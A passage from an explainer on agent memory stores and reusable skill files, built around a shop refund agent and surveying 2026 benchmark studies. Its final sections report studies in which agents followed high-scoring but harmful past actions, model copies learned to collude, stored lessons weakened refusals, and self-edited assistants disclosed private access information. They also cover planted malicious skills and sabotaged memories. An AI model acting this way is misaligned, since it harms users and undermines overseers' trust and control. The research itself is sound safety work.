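| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 53.9% |

The evidence of harm is stronger for Llama. With the larger model's memories, Llama's score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.0% to 56.6%. With its own memories, the score fell to 63.2%, so only part of the drop came from using another model's memories. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell mostly because its accuracy on one programming test, HumanEval, dropped from 42.7% to 34.1%. Its accuracy fell by 1.6 points on the harder mathematics problems and rose slightly on the other two tests.

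Chang and colleagues think the stored guidance mixes useful knowledge with the habits of the model that produced it. For example, a large model might skip steps that a smaller one needs. MemCollab is meant to remove those habits by giving both models the same problem and comparing their solutions. The stronger model's solution is preferred unless only the weaker model succeeds. A model then compares the preferred solution with the rejected one and writes down a principle to follow and an error to avoid. In one probability problem, the rejected solution had treated dependent events as independent, so the lesson was to work through the cases and account for what had already happened.

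The stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also benefited. Its average score rose from 70.8% without memory to 79.6% with lessons from comparing its solutions with the 7B model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, comparing solutions from the same model accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary memories, but Llama gained only from comparisons with another model.

The method also needs correct answers to the practice problems, and the receiving model has to attempt them. The model retrieves only lessons from comparisons in which it took part. The method can therefore build a shared store, but it doesn't make an old store safe to give to a model that has never seen the tasks.

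The two papers' results may differ because their memories contain different things. In the bank experiment, the action in a corrected rule came from the benchmark's verified answer, so the model that wrote the rule had little room to add its own habits. The guidance from Qwen2.5-32B described how that model reasoned. If this explanation is right, a shop can more safely give a new model its 30-day limit and the exact steps for opening a repair order than the old model's general advice on handling complaints. Neither paper tests the explanation directly. Before moving the memory store to a new model, the shop should run the same claims with an empty memory store, with the old notes, and with notes the new model has written from the same corrections.

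## Writing procedure files that an agent can reuse

A rule in a memory store is usually a sentence or two about one situation, whereas a refund procedure has several steps and some exceptions. A person who knows the procedure can write it down before the agent has handled any claims. Anthropic's Agent Skills format gives such a procedure a fixed layout so that different agents can find and load it.

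### The folder and its three loading stages

A SKILL.md file opens with a header that gives the skill's name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in the body. Any scripts, reference files and templates go in the same folder. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the standard limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024, and recommends a body of under 500 lines.

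According to the Agent Skills site, an agent loads skills in three stages. In discovery, it sees only their names and descriptions. In activation, it reads the body of a skill that matches the task, and in execution it opens reference files and runs scripts as needed. For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF files keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in. The agent can also list a form's fields by running a script included in the skill, without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

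Suppose an agent has 50 skills, each with a 100-token description and a 5,000-token body. Loading all 50 bodies before the customer's first message would take up 250,000 tokens, or 25% of a one-million-token window. With staged loading, an agent that needs one skill reads all 50 descriptions (5,000 tokens) and one body (5,000 tokens), for a total of 10,000.

Most bodies are shorter than that. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SkillsBench* that the median SKILL.md file among some 767,000 public skills is about 1,200 tokens long, so 50 typical bodies would take up about 60,000 tokens. But staged loading requires the agent to choose a skill from its description alone, so it may never load a good procedure that has a poor description.

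### A skill for the refund agent

The shop's developer could write this file:

```
---
name: refund-claims
description: Decides refund claims. Use when a customer asks for money back or reports a faulty, damaged or wrong item.
---
1. If the customer reports an injury, pass the case to a colleague and stop.
2. Read the delivery date in the order record. If it is missing, pass the case to a colleague and stop.
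3. Run scripts/count_days.py with the delivery date and the date of the claim.
4. If the result is 30 or less, issue the refund. If it is 31 or more, decline and open a repair order.
5. Check that the order record now shows the refund or the repair order.
6. Reply to the customer. If you declined, read references/declining.md first.
```

The lines of hyphens mark the start and end of the header, and the name identifies the skill. The first sentence of the description gives the skill's purpose. The second lists the situations that call for it in words a customer might use, because someone with a leaking kettle may never write "refund".

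Injuries come first because an agent working through the list in order might otherwise decline the claim before reaching that exception. Step 2 takes the date from the order record because customers misremember dates, and it covers a missing date so that the agent doesn't guess. The script in step 3 does the subtraction the same way every time, including across the end of a month. Step 4 assigns a decision to every day. Step 5 is there because an agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having issued it. The advice on wording in step 6 enters the context only if the agent has declined a claim.

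The file doesn't explain what a refund is, because the model can already do that, or advise the agent to be polite, because the system prompt covers that. Zhang and colleagues read 419 skills in which their checks had found no defects, all from popular code repositories. These files consistently recorded local conventions rather than general knowledge that a model could produce unaided.

### Files that load in every session

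Coding agents also read instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. These files typically describe a project's folders, commands and conventions, and the harness loads them whether or not they are relevant to the task. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They ran four pairs of model and harness on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The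 model-written files also raised the cost of a task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Many of the files contained an overview of the project's folders, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

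The text therefore changed the agents' behaviour without making them clearly more successful. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether the file worked, depending on whether they counted solved tasks or checked that the agent used uv. The experiment may have missed some benefits because it scored whether the code worked, not whether it followed the project's preferred style, and covered only Python, which models know well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to instructions that the project's other documents don't already contain.

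An agent can receive such information at the start or look it up. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares loading the whole file with giving the agent a hint about where to find it. In all but one of the repositories, the hint pointed to a broader, automatically generated set of pages, so the two conditions differed in content as well as timing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies as null or conflicting results. Some harnesses combine the two approaches. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several that load a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads a file in that subfolder.

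The shop's rule against revealing one customer's orders to another belongs in the system prompt, which loads every time. The refund procedure belongs in a skill if the agent also handles deliveries and invoices. If nearly every conversation is about a refund, the developer should put the steps in the system prompt too, because a skill would save little context and the agent might not open it.

### How much skills help

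To measure the effect of skills, Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks in eight fields and paired them with skills that experts had chosen. They tested 18 pairs of model and harness, running each task three times with the skills and three times without. A program checked every result. The task instructions never named the skills, so the agents had to find them through their descriptions.

In the current version of *SkillsBench*, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues, among others, cite a gain of 16.2 points from an earlier version. All 18 pairs of model and harness improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the open-source harness OpenHands, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1 in the same harness.

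| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
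| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller in software and mathematics because models learn more about those fields in training. One task with a large gain required the agent to use river-flow records to find measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the probability distribution that the United States Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the functions that calculate it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

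These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they used skills that they had rated in the top quarter of public skills for quality. They also did not compare the skills with placebo text of the same length.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering and found almost no average effect. They had a model write ten tasks for each skill, based on the skill's stated scope. Four pairs of model and harness then attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the skills to 76.9% with them. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no significant effect.

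With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five skills would cross it by chance even if none had any effect, so six crossing it is weak evidence on its own. Two of the six results are more convincing. A skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the average score by 17.7 points. The tasks required the library, and all 40 runs with the skill used it, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the average score by 17.0 points, and lowered it by at least 16 points for each of the four pairs.

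Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in another with the same model. They conclude that a skill's value depends on the harness. This is surely partly true, but random variation alone will often make a skill with no effect appear to help in one harness and hurt in the other. They ran each task only once per condition, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

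The two benchmarks disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Software engineering was one of the fields with the smallest gains in *SkillsBench*. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a third of the paired runs passed every check both with and without the skill, so the skill could not improve them. That benchmark also kept skills that turned out to be useless. A team that installs an unfamiliar public skill for work its agent already does well should expect a result closer to the one in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. A carefully written skill for a procedure the model doesn't know is more like those in *SkillsBench*.

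### Choosing a published skill

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the skills in *SkillsBench* with published ones. For each of the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, they searched 37,596 published skills for alternatives. A language model ranked the candidates by relevance, and the researchers tested the top five.

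They noticed that a skill could match a task's topic but leave out important steps, so they also ranked the five by the operations they supported. A model broke each task into operations and judged whether the skill supported each one fully (F), supported it partly (P), omitted it or conflicted with the task's requirements (C). The score for a task with n operations was

(F + 0.5P − C)/n

Suppose the refund task has four operations: reading the delivery date, counting the days, applying the 30-day limit and opening a repair order. A published skill that fully covers the first two, applies a fixed 60-day limit and gives only general advice about repairs would score (2 − 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. A skill that fully covers the first three but omits repairs would score 0.75, even if its description mentions refunds less often.

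| Model and harness | No skill | Most relevant published skill | Best by operations | Benchmark's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The most relevant published skill made Qwen worse than having no skill. Ranking by operations improved the first choice for all three pairs, but each improvement was only three or four extra successes in 69 runs. Cheng and colleagues also devised the ranking after seeing how the candidates had performed on these tasks. The ranking needs a test on new tasks, though checking a skill step by step against the job is sensible anyway.

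### Not found, not followed or wrong for the setting

When a skill doesn't help, the developer can check the logs to see whether the agent opened the file, whether it followed the steps, and whether those steps suited the task. Each kind of failure needs a different fix.

An agent may fail to find a skill because its description is poor. Zhang and colleagues ran automatic checks on 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. That figure overstates the problem because it includes harmless faults, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. More importantly, 52.3% of the files gave no guidance on when to use the skill. In a test with 20,000 skills, a keyword search ranked the target skill first 88.5% of the time if its description passed the checks and 82.6% of the time if it didn't. The gap may be different for real agents, which usually have a language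 model choose from the descriptions.

The number of available skills matters too. In *SkillsBench*, where each task came with only a few, Li and colleagues found that finding the right skill was usually not the main obstacle. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made agents search a collection of 34,000 skills. The benefit of having skills shrank as the conditions became more realistic, and almost disappeared once the researchers removed the skills that experts had chosen for the tasks. Without those skills, an agent could search perfectly and still find nothing suitable. To tell a search failure from a bad skill, the shop's developer can put the refund skill directly into the context. If late refunds stop only then, the agent had been failing to find the skill, and she should rewrite its description.

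An agent can also open the file and then ignore part of it. Li and colleagues observed agents that acknowledged a skill's content but didn't use it, and they suggest that instructions read early lose influence during long tasks. A log of a refund case might show that the agent read the skill but never ran the script that counts the days. Shortening the file may help. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with short or medium-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with the longest skills gained only 0.7. But there were only five tasks with the longest skills, and the groups had different tasks, so length may not be the cause. The harness has to enforce any step that the agent must never skip.

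Combining several skills can cause similar trouble. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18.0 for tasks with one. Cheng and colleagues found that agents did better when the instructions divided the work into stages with goals, or specified which files each step needed from earlier steps, than when they only listed the order of the skills. Specifying the files helped further mainly on tasks with five or six skills. There were only 11 such tasks, so the extra gain of 3 to 12 points amounts to one to four runs out of 33.

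The most troublesome skills are those the agent finds and follows even though they don't suit the setting. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write four files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in the right place and passed all 16 checks. With it, the model used the template's folder and failed 14. Of 118 cases in which a skill caused the agent to fail at least half the checks, 39 involved a missing or misplaced file.

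A skill can also steer an agent away from a simple method that works and towards a harder one that it can't manage. Thirteen *SkillsBench* tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54. That could be chance, but the logs point to a cause in one of the two tasks with that drop. The task was to schedule exams, and the skill recommended integer programming, a mathematical method of finding the best schedule. When Cheng and colleagues gave the task to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex, it passed all three runs without the skills, in one case by improving a rough schedule step by step, but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills. When its solver stopped in one run, it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

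Skill authors can reduce this risk by stating when a procedure applies and giving a simpler alternative in case it fails. Examples shouldn't contain folder names or limits that the task might set differently. If the shop copies a refund skill from another company, the developer should check both the steps and the templates for that company's time limit.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

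An agent can write a skill much faster than an expert can, but Li and colleagues found that such skills lowered performance. They ran the experiment in two sessions. In the first, an agent read the task and wrote one or more skills, with instructions not to solve the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. These are the pass rates:

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills chosen by experts |
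|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers read the logs of selected runs. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the new skills in 10 of the 12 runs they examined. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. In one case, the first agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second agent produced anything.

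Some skills also presented mistakes as fact. One wrongly listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In two runs, the agent used the script without checking it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ten days later, however, the researchers changed the checking program to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, which weakens this example. In the clearest success, the skill was close to an answer key, because its author had written it in the same environment as the test and it named the exact parts of the web page that needed fixing.

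These findings don't fully explain the drop. A skill that the agent never opens can't help, but it shouldn't lower the pass rate by 11 points either. Codex lacked 3 of its 261 runs and Gemini CLI lacked 8, but even if the researchers counted all of these as failures, the missing runs would explain at most 1.1 and 3.1 points. The researchers also chose the logs for their extreme results, so the logs can't show how common each problem was. The experiment is good evidence that this way of producing skills doesn't work, but weaker evidence that models write bad procedures.

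Zhang and colleagues found an average of 3.2 defects in public files that carried a mark of AI generation and 2.3 in the rest. This doesn't show that AI authorship caused the extra defects, because many AI-written files have no such mark and careless authors may be more likely to leave one in.

### Improving a skill from experience

Several systems let a model write skills and then revise them using the results of real attempts. *Memento-Skills* revises a skill after failures. If the refund agent paid a claim because the order record had no delivery date, such a system could add the instruction in step 2 to pass these cases to a colleague.

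*Trace2Skill* (2026) collects the logs of many attempts before changing the skill. A model proposes a change to the file for each log, in parallel. The system then combines the proposals into one skill, with widely useful instructions in SKILL.md and rarer details in the supporting files. The proposals need to be considered together because a change that fixes one claim may break another. For example, the model might use one log to propose refunding a customer on day 32 because the parcel reached a neighbour first, while ten other logs are consistent with the 30-day limit. A careful revision would keep the limit and put the neighbour's case in a reference file, if the shop allows that exception.

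The paper states its goal as an inequality:

P(S*, D_test) > P(S₀, D_test)

Here S₀ is the original skill, S* is the revised one, and P is the agent's pass rate on a set of tasks. D_test excludes the tasks whose logs the system used to revise the skill, so a skill that merely stored the answers to those tasks would gain little. A human expert can write the starting skill, or a model can write it from general knowledge alone. In the second case, the method starts with much the same kind of draft that failed in *SkillsBench*.

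*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) also begins with a draft written by a model. The drafting instructions call for a procedure that covers a whole family of tasks and includes only guidance that would change the agent's behaviour. They also call for checkpoints, input checks and a fallback if a step fails. The researchers removed the skills that came with the *SkillsBench* tasks, so the draft was the only skill the agent could see.

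Some of the paper's test tasks favour revision. It uses 70 tasks from *SWE-Skills-Bench* that an earlier project, SkillRevise, selected because agents did poorly on them both without a skill and with one they had written themselves. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. Some may also have looked hard only because of bad luck in the selection runs, in which case their scores would rise in a new test without any revision. A fair comparison therefore has to rerun the original draft alongside the revised skill.

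Feedback plausibly explains why revision succeeded while the self-written skills in *SkillsBench* failed. The agents in *SkillsBench* had no results to learn from when they wrote their skills, and nobody tested the skills before use, whereas the revision methods change a draft after seeing what happened. *ReasoningBank* supports this explanation, since its agents gained from lessons about their own attempts even though the model judging those attempts was often wrong. But its harness also placed the lessons directly in the context, while many of the self-written skills in *SkillsBench* were never opened, so better delivery could account for part of the gain.

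Testing a revised skill on held-out tasks shows whether the revision works beyond the cases that prompted it, but this improves the skill only if someone uses the results to reject bad revisions. Once the tasks have been used to choose a revision, they no longer provide an independent test of it. Suppose a system writes ten versions of the refund skill, each of which would handle 70% of claims correctly in the long run, and tries each on a different set of 20 claims. The best of the ten will score about 85% on average by luck alone. The developer needs to test the chosen version on another set of unused claims to find out that it is no better than the others.

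To test the role of feedback, she can have the same model write a draft and then revise it in two ways, once with the logs and results of 40 practice claims and once with only a request to improve the text. Both revisions should have the same token budget. She then tests the draft and both revisions on new claims, loading each directly into the agent's context, and compares the results with those of an agent that has no skill. If only the revision based on results beats the draft, the feedback made the difference. If the draft already beats having no skill, a failure in ordinary use would more likely come from how the agent finds and loads the file. Anthropic similarly advises running the agent on representative tasks first and writing the skill to fix the failures that appear.

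## Keeping stored memories and skills from going wrong

An agent's notes and skills need upkeep even after passing their first tests. A model that rewrites them can drop details, and an unchanged note can become wrong when the shop changes its procedures. An agent can also draw a harmful lesson from work that went well.

### Detail lost in summaries

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how much information a summary loses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drug compounds, each with an exact value, and had it compress the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then asked it for 20 of the facts, chosen at random. The model answered 8 correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 12. The same model found facts almost perfectly in uncompressed lists of up to 7,000 facts, so the summary caused the loss.

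The 60% figure is rough because it comes from 20 questions and a single random seed, and 3,000 characters leave only 1.5 characters per fact. In another test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 25% of questions after the text shrank to half its length and none after it shrank to a fifth, which is worse than the first result despite much milder compression. The share lost probably depends heavily on the kind of facts and the instructions for the summary.

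Their second experiment has more bearing on behaviour. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project that contained 20 constraints, such as a ban on a popular database and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Each constraint came up once, in passing. A model then summarised the conversation, did more work, summarised again, and so on. These are averages over five runs:

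| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints kept | Constraints lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 53% |

The remaining constraints survived in part. The model reported when a fact about a compound was missing, but when a constraint was missing, it reverted to the usual choice with no sign of doubt. A refund agent that lost the 30-day limit this way might apply the limit most common in other shops, and its replies would look as confident as before. The developer can check for this by running the same test claim before and after each compaction.

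To fix this, Zahn and Chana store each fact separately, under a key made from its subject and property, so that a program can look it up exactly. This method recovered every fact and constraint in the two experiments, although one lookup in five failed when the question used an unusual name for the property. But an agent has no reason to look up a ban on a database if its context no longer contains the ban. Constraints are therefore safer in a fixed part of the context that compaction does not change.

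*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a test in which compaction programs kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. A separate step that extracted the constraints and pinned them in the context preserved most of them. The review also cites a comparison on software repair tasks in which replacing old tool results with short placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less. So a harness can often make room by removing bulky records instead of having a model rewrite the conversation.

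### Editing one item at a time

A memory store can lose detail in the same way if a model rewrites all of it after every task. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives 20 rewrites is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The loss can also happen all at once, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60 its store held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the store into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no memory. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often collapse occurs. A sudden drop in the store's length is still an easy sign to monitor.

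Their own system, ACE, keeps a list of short items called a playbook. Each item has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it as helpful and how often as harmful. After a task, the model draws lessons from the attempt in one call and turns them into new or changed items in another. An ordinary program then merges these into the list. Since the model never rewrites the whole list, it can't drop the rule about injuries while adding one about lamps.

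Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with a version that lacked these item-by-item updates, both using DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the agent completed 63.7% without a playbook, 67.3% with a playbook built without item-by-item updates, and 76.2% with one built with them. The playbook helped a little even without these updates, so collapse isn't inevitable, but the updates accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points gained.

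ACE's method of removing near-duplicates needs care in a store of rules. It compares items as vectors, and two rules that differ only in a number have very similar vectors. In Zahn and Chana's tests, a vector search picked the right entry from a group of near-identical ones only 20% of the time. A clean-up step that uses the same comparison could delete "refund headphones up to day 14" as a copy of "refund kettles up to day 30".

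Careful editing also preserves mistakes. When labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7% with no playbook, but only 67.3% when ACE updated a playbook during the task without knowing the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested sabotage by instructing a model to write harmful lessons. With the correct answers available and no sabotage, ACE scored 78.3%. One harmful update in every five steps reduced that to 76.1%, and a harmful update at every step reduced it to 66.7%, below the score with no playbook. The agent could tolerate a minority of bad items as long as reliable feedback kept adding good ones.

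### Memories that go out of date

In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) let agents build up memories in one version of a task and then changed the task. In one setting, a simulated shopping site called WebShop, an agent modelled on Voyager succeeded in 85% of 20 rounds before the change and in none after the researchers changed the meanings of familiar parts of the site.

An agent without memory scored 15% before the change and 5% afterwards. The old memories had therefore stopped helping, but a difference of one round in 20 doesn't show that they did harm. A second test, which changed the site's hidden rules, gives better evidence of harm. The Voyager-style agent's score fell from 98.8 before the change to 75 after it, when the agent without memory scored 87.5. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result, in which stores that only ever added entries did worse than no memory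 once earlier facts had reversed.

The model takes each record as evidence of what will work now, so it favours methods that worked in the past. Suppose an agent has ten records of opening a repair order successfully with a certain form, and then the shop replaces the form. After the first failure, the store holds ten successes and one failure. If each record doubles or halves the odds, as in the simple rule used earlier, the old form is still favoured by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Asking the agent to review its notes for contradictions won't help much, because the old records are consistent with each other.

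An outdated memory can also prevent the agent from finding out that the memory is wrong. Yin and Du tested this on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid and must avoid holes. They first put a hole below one square, then later made it safe to step down from that square again. One agent always replaced a stored result with the latest one, so a single step down would have corrected its record, but it never took that step in the 381 moves it made after the second change. Similarly, a note that the payment system rejects refunds above £200 could stop the refund agent from attempting larger refunds long after the shop has fixed the fault.

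GLOVE is a program that checks an agent's memories against the results of its actions. After each action, it finds the stored results of the same action in the same situation and calculates what share of them match the new result. If that share stays below a threshold for several encounters in a row, the program has the agent repeat the action, deletes the old records and stores the new results. With GLOVE, the Voyager-style agent succeeded in 90% of rounds after the first change to the shopping site and 95% after a second change.

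Repeating an action can be expensive when its result varies. Yin and Du show that the number of repeats α is sufficient if

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/e²

where K is the number of possible results, δ is the accepted chance of a bad estimate, and e is the largest acceptable total error in the estimated probabilities. With two possible results, a 5% chance of a bad estimate and a total error of 0.5 (0.25 for each probability), the formula gives 36 repeats. An action that always has the same result needs only one.

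Some actions, such as a shop issuing a refund, can't be repeated 36 times to see what happens. In these cases, GLOVE can withhold the doubtful record and wait for the situation to come up again. On FrozenLake, this slower version recovered from the two changes by episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when the agent could repeat its actions.

Some changes don't show up in the results. If the shop shortens its refund limit from 30 days to 20, the payment system will still accept a refund on day 25, and the customer will still be pleased. Yin and Du acknowledge that no method based on experience can detect a change that affects neither outcomes nor feedback. Whoever changes the policy has to find and correct the rules that depend on it.

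### Harmful lessons from successful work

A memory usually records which actions scored well, but the score is an imperfect measure of what people wanted. For example, a refund agent that learned from customer ratings would come to favour granting refunds after the deadline, because customers rate those decisions highly.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose actions that scored well in the past but go against the interests of the user or the business. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a stored history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose such actions in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The comparison runs produced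 no unsafe replies.

The researchers made the histories misleading on purpose, so the 60% measures how readily a model follows a bad score, not how often an agent would build up such a history by itself. They report similar results from simulated conversations in which the agent built up its own history, but those conversations were harder to run in large numbers.

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate scores if they come from a narrow range of tasks. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let models solve mathematics problems either directly or with a coding tool. A correct answer scored 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. They deducted 0.2 units for each direct attempt and 0.7 for each attempt with the tool. If the model can solve an easy problem either way, working directly scores 1.0 and using the tool scores 0.5. On a hard problem,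 using the tool gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, since 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the difference between the two deductions.

The researchers gave each model a history of its choices and rewards on easy problems and then tested it on hard ones. The control was the same model with an empty history. Two of the four models were versions of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained further to use the tool appropriately:

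| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The rewards for the easy problems were correct, but the models carried the habit over to problems where it didn't help. The extra training didn't prevent this, and both trained versions ended up less accurate than the original. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. A history of equal length that included hard problems would have been a stronger control, because it would have separated the effect of easy successes from that of a longer context.

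Han and colleagues also had eight copies of a model play a game with a shared, stored history of results. Colluding benefited them only if enough of them did it. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes in the history led more copies to collude in later rounds. When the game required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion.

Experience of completing tasks can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs three times and save strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context, while the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. But the strategies also made the context longer, so this comparison alone can't show that their content caused the change.

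Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, included the missing control. Their agents used Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank to store workflows and lessons from harmless tasks only. In one experiment with ReasoningBank, the control replaced the retrieved lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often each agent carried out harmful requests in a web browser:

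| Model | No memory | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length had little effect, so the content of the lessons caused most of the rise. The rise was larger when more lessons were retrieved at once. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described ordinary steps for completing a task, such as opening something and then placing an object in it, and did not cover when to stop. In some cases, the lesson had only taught the agent the correct output format, which let it complete a harmful task that it had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up 18% to 39% of the household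 cases, depending on the model, so part of the rise there came from greater competence rather than weaker caution.

When Zhao and colleagues also stored refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but turned down more legitimate ones. The refund agent could likewise start turning down valid claims if its store filled up with declined ones.

These experiments mostly measured behaviour on plainly harmful requests or on histories that researchers had written. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler failures in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They built 48 sequences of tasks. In the first part of each, the assistant could respond to feedback by editing its operating instructions, memory procedures or skills. The researchers then stopped further edits and gave the same new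 tasks to the assistant and to a copy that had never changed itself. In one sequence, feedback led the assistant to adopt a rule that helped at the time but later caused it to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need. The unchanged copy kept that information private.

The self-editing agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one combination of model and type of edit, but they had safety failures in every combination. The unchanged agents had none, because the researchers searched for tasks that the unchanged agent would handle safely and the edited one would not. *SEABENCH* therefore shows that ordinary feedback can lead to a harmful edit in recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, but its failure rates don't estimate how often this happens in normal use. The researchers also used Kimi K2.5, one of the three models under test, to judge whether an earlier edit had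 caused each failure. They found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning could catch much of the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

An attacker can also plant harmful instructions in a memory store or a published skill. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 public skills and flagged 620 as potentially malicious, and manual review confirmed 400 of them.

### A maintenance procedure

The shop's developer can give each item in the store a short record of its own:

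```
id: refund-017
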